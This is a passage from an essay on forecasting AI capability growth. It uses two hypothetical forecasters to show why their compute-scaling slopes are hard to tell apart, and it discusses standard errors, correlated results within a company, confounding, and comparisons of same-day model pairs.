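Waiting for forecasts to resolve on more dates may do little to show whose curve is right. Suppose Ana believes that ten times the compute adds one doubling to the time horizon and that better algorithms add 2.3 doublings a year. Ben believes that ten times the compute adds three doublings and that better algorithms add 0.9 a year. If compute keeps growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, both predict three doublings a year, and both could have a perfect record after a decade. But if compute stopped growing, Ana would forecast 2.3 doublings a year and Ben 0.9.

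Ana's and Ben's forecasts differ only when compute growth departs from its trend. In a year when compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.7, Ana expects 2.5 doublings and Ben expects 1.5. The difference, a factor of two, is about the size of METR's error bars on a single measurement.

### Scoring many models at once

A market can learn about the slope faster if it scores forecasts for many models of different sizes released at about the same time. For independent results, the uncertainty of an estimated slope is roughly

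$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here σ is the scatter of results around the line, s is the spread of compute and n is the number of results. If σ is 1.3 doublings, as in the earlier ladder of contracts, and the largest run typically ends up 0.2 orders of magnitude above or below its trend, 42 yearly results give a standard error of about 1 for the slope. That is half the difference between Ana's slope and Ben's. With the same σ, 42 models released in the same quarter with a compute spread of one order of magnitude give a standard error of 0.2.

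Real results aren't independent, however, because one company's models share staff, data and code, so they tend to do well or badly together. Suppose there are 40 models, five from each of eight companies, and each company's models are about the same size. If the correlation between results from the same company is 0.5, the 40 models provide as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.36. If every company instead releases both small and large models, the user can compare sizes within each company, and any advantage that all its models share cancels out.

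Companies also learn from one another, so a new method can spread through the industry. If it helps large models more than small ones, rather than raising every score equally, it changes the slope at that date for every company. Adding more models from the same quarter won't average out that change, and only results from other dates can show whether the slope was unusual. More models won't remove confounding either. If larger runs keep going to better-staffed companies, more data will only make the estimate of the association between compute and performance more precise.

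The fairest test of a compute curve may be the contract described earlier on the performance gap between the largest and smallest models that a company releases on the same day. Release date is little help here, because a forecast based on date alone would put the gap at zero. A forecaster who consistently beats that forecast must know something about size or about factors that vary with it.

Comparing a single pair of models is still unreliable, because models differ so much in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with ten times the compute of the other in its pair should score 0.79 higher in log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.70, and would do worse in roughly one pair out of eight.

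Fifty independent pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.10, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.79 from one of 0.41, but they would require 100 different models. Although ten models can form 45 pairs, each model appears in nine of them, so one unusually good model would distort a fifth of the sample.
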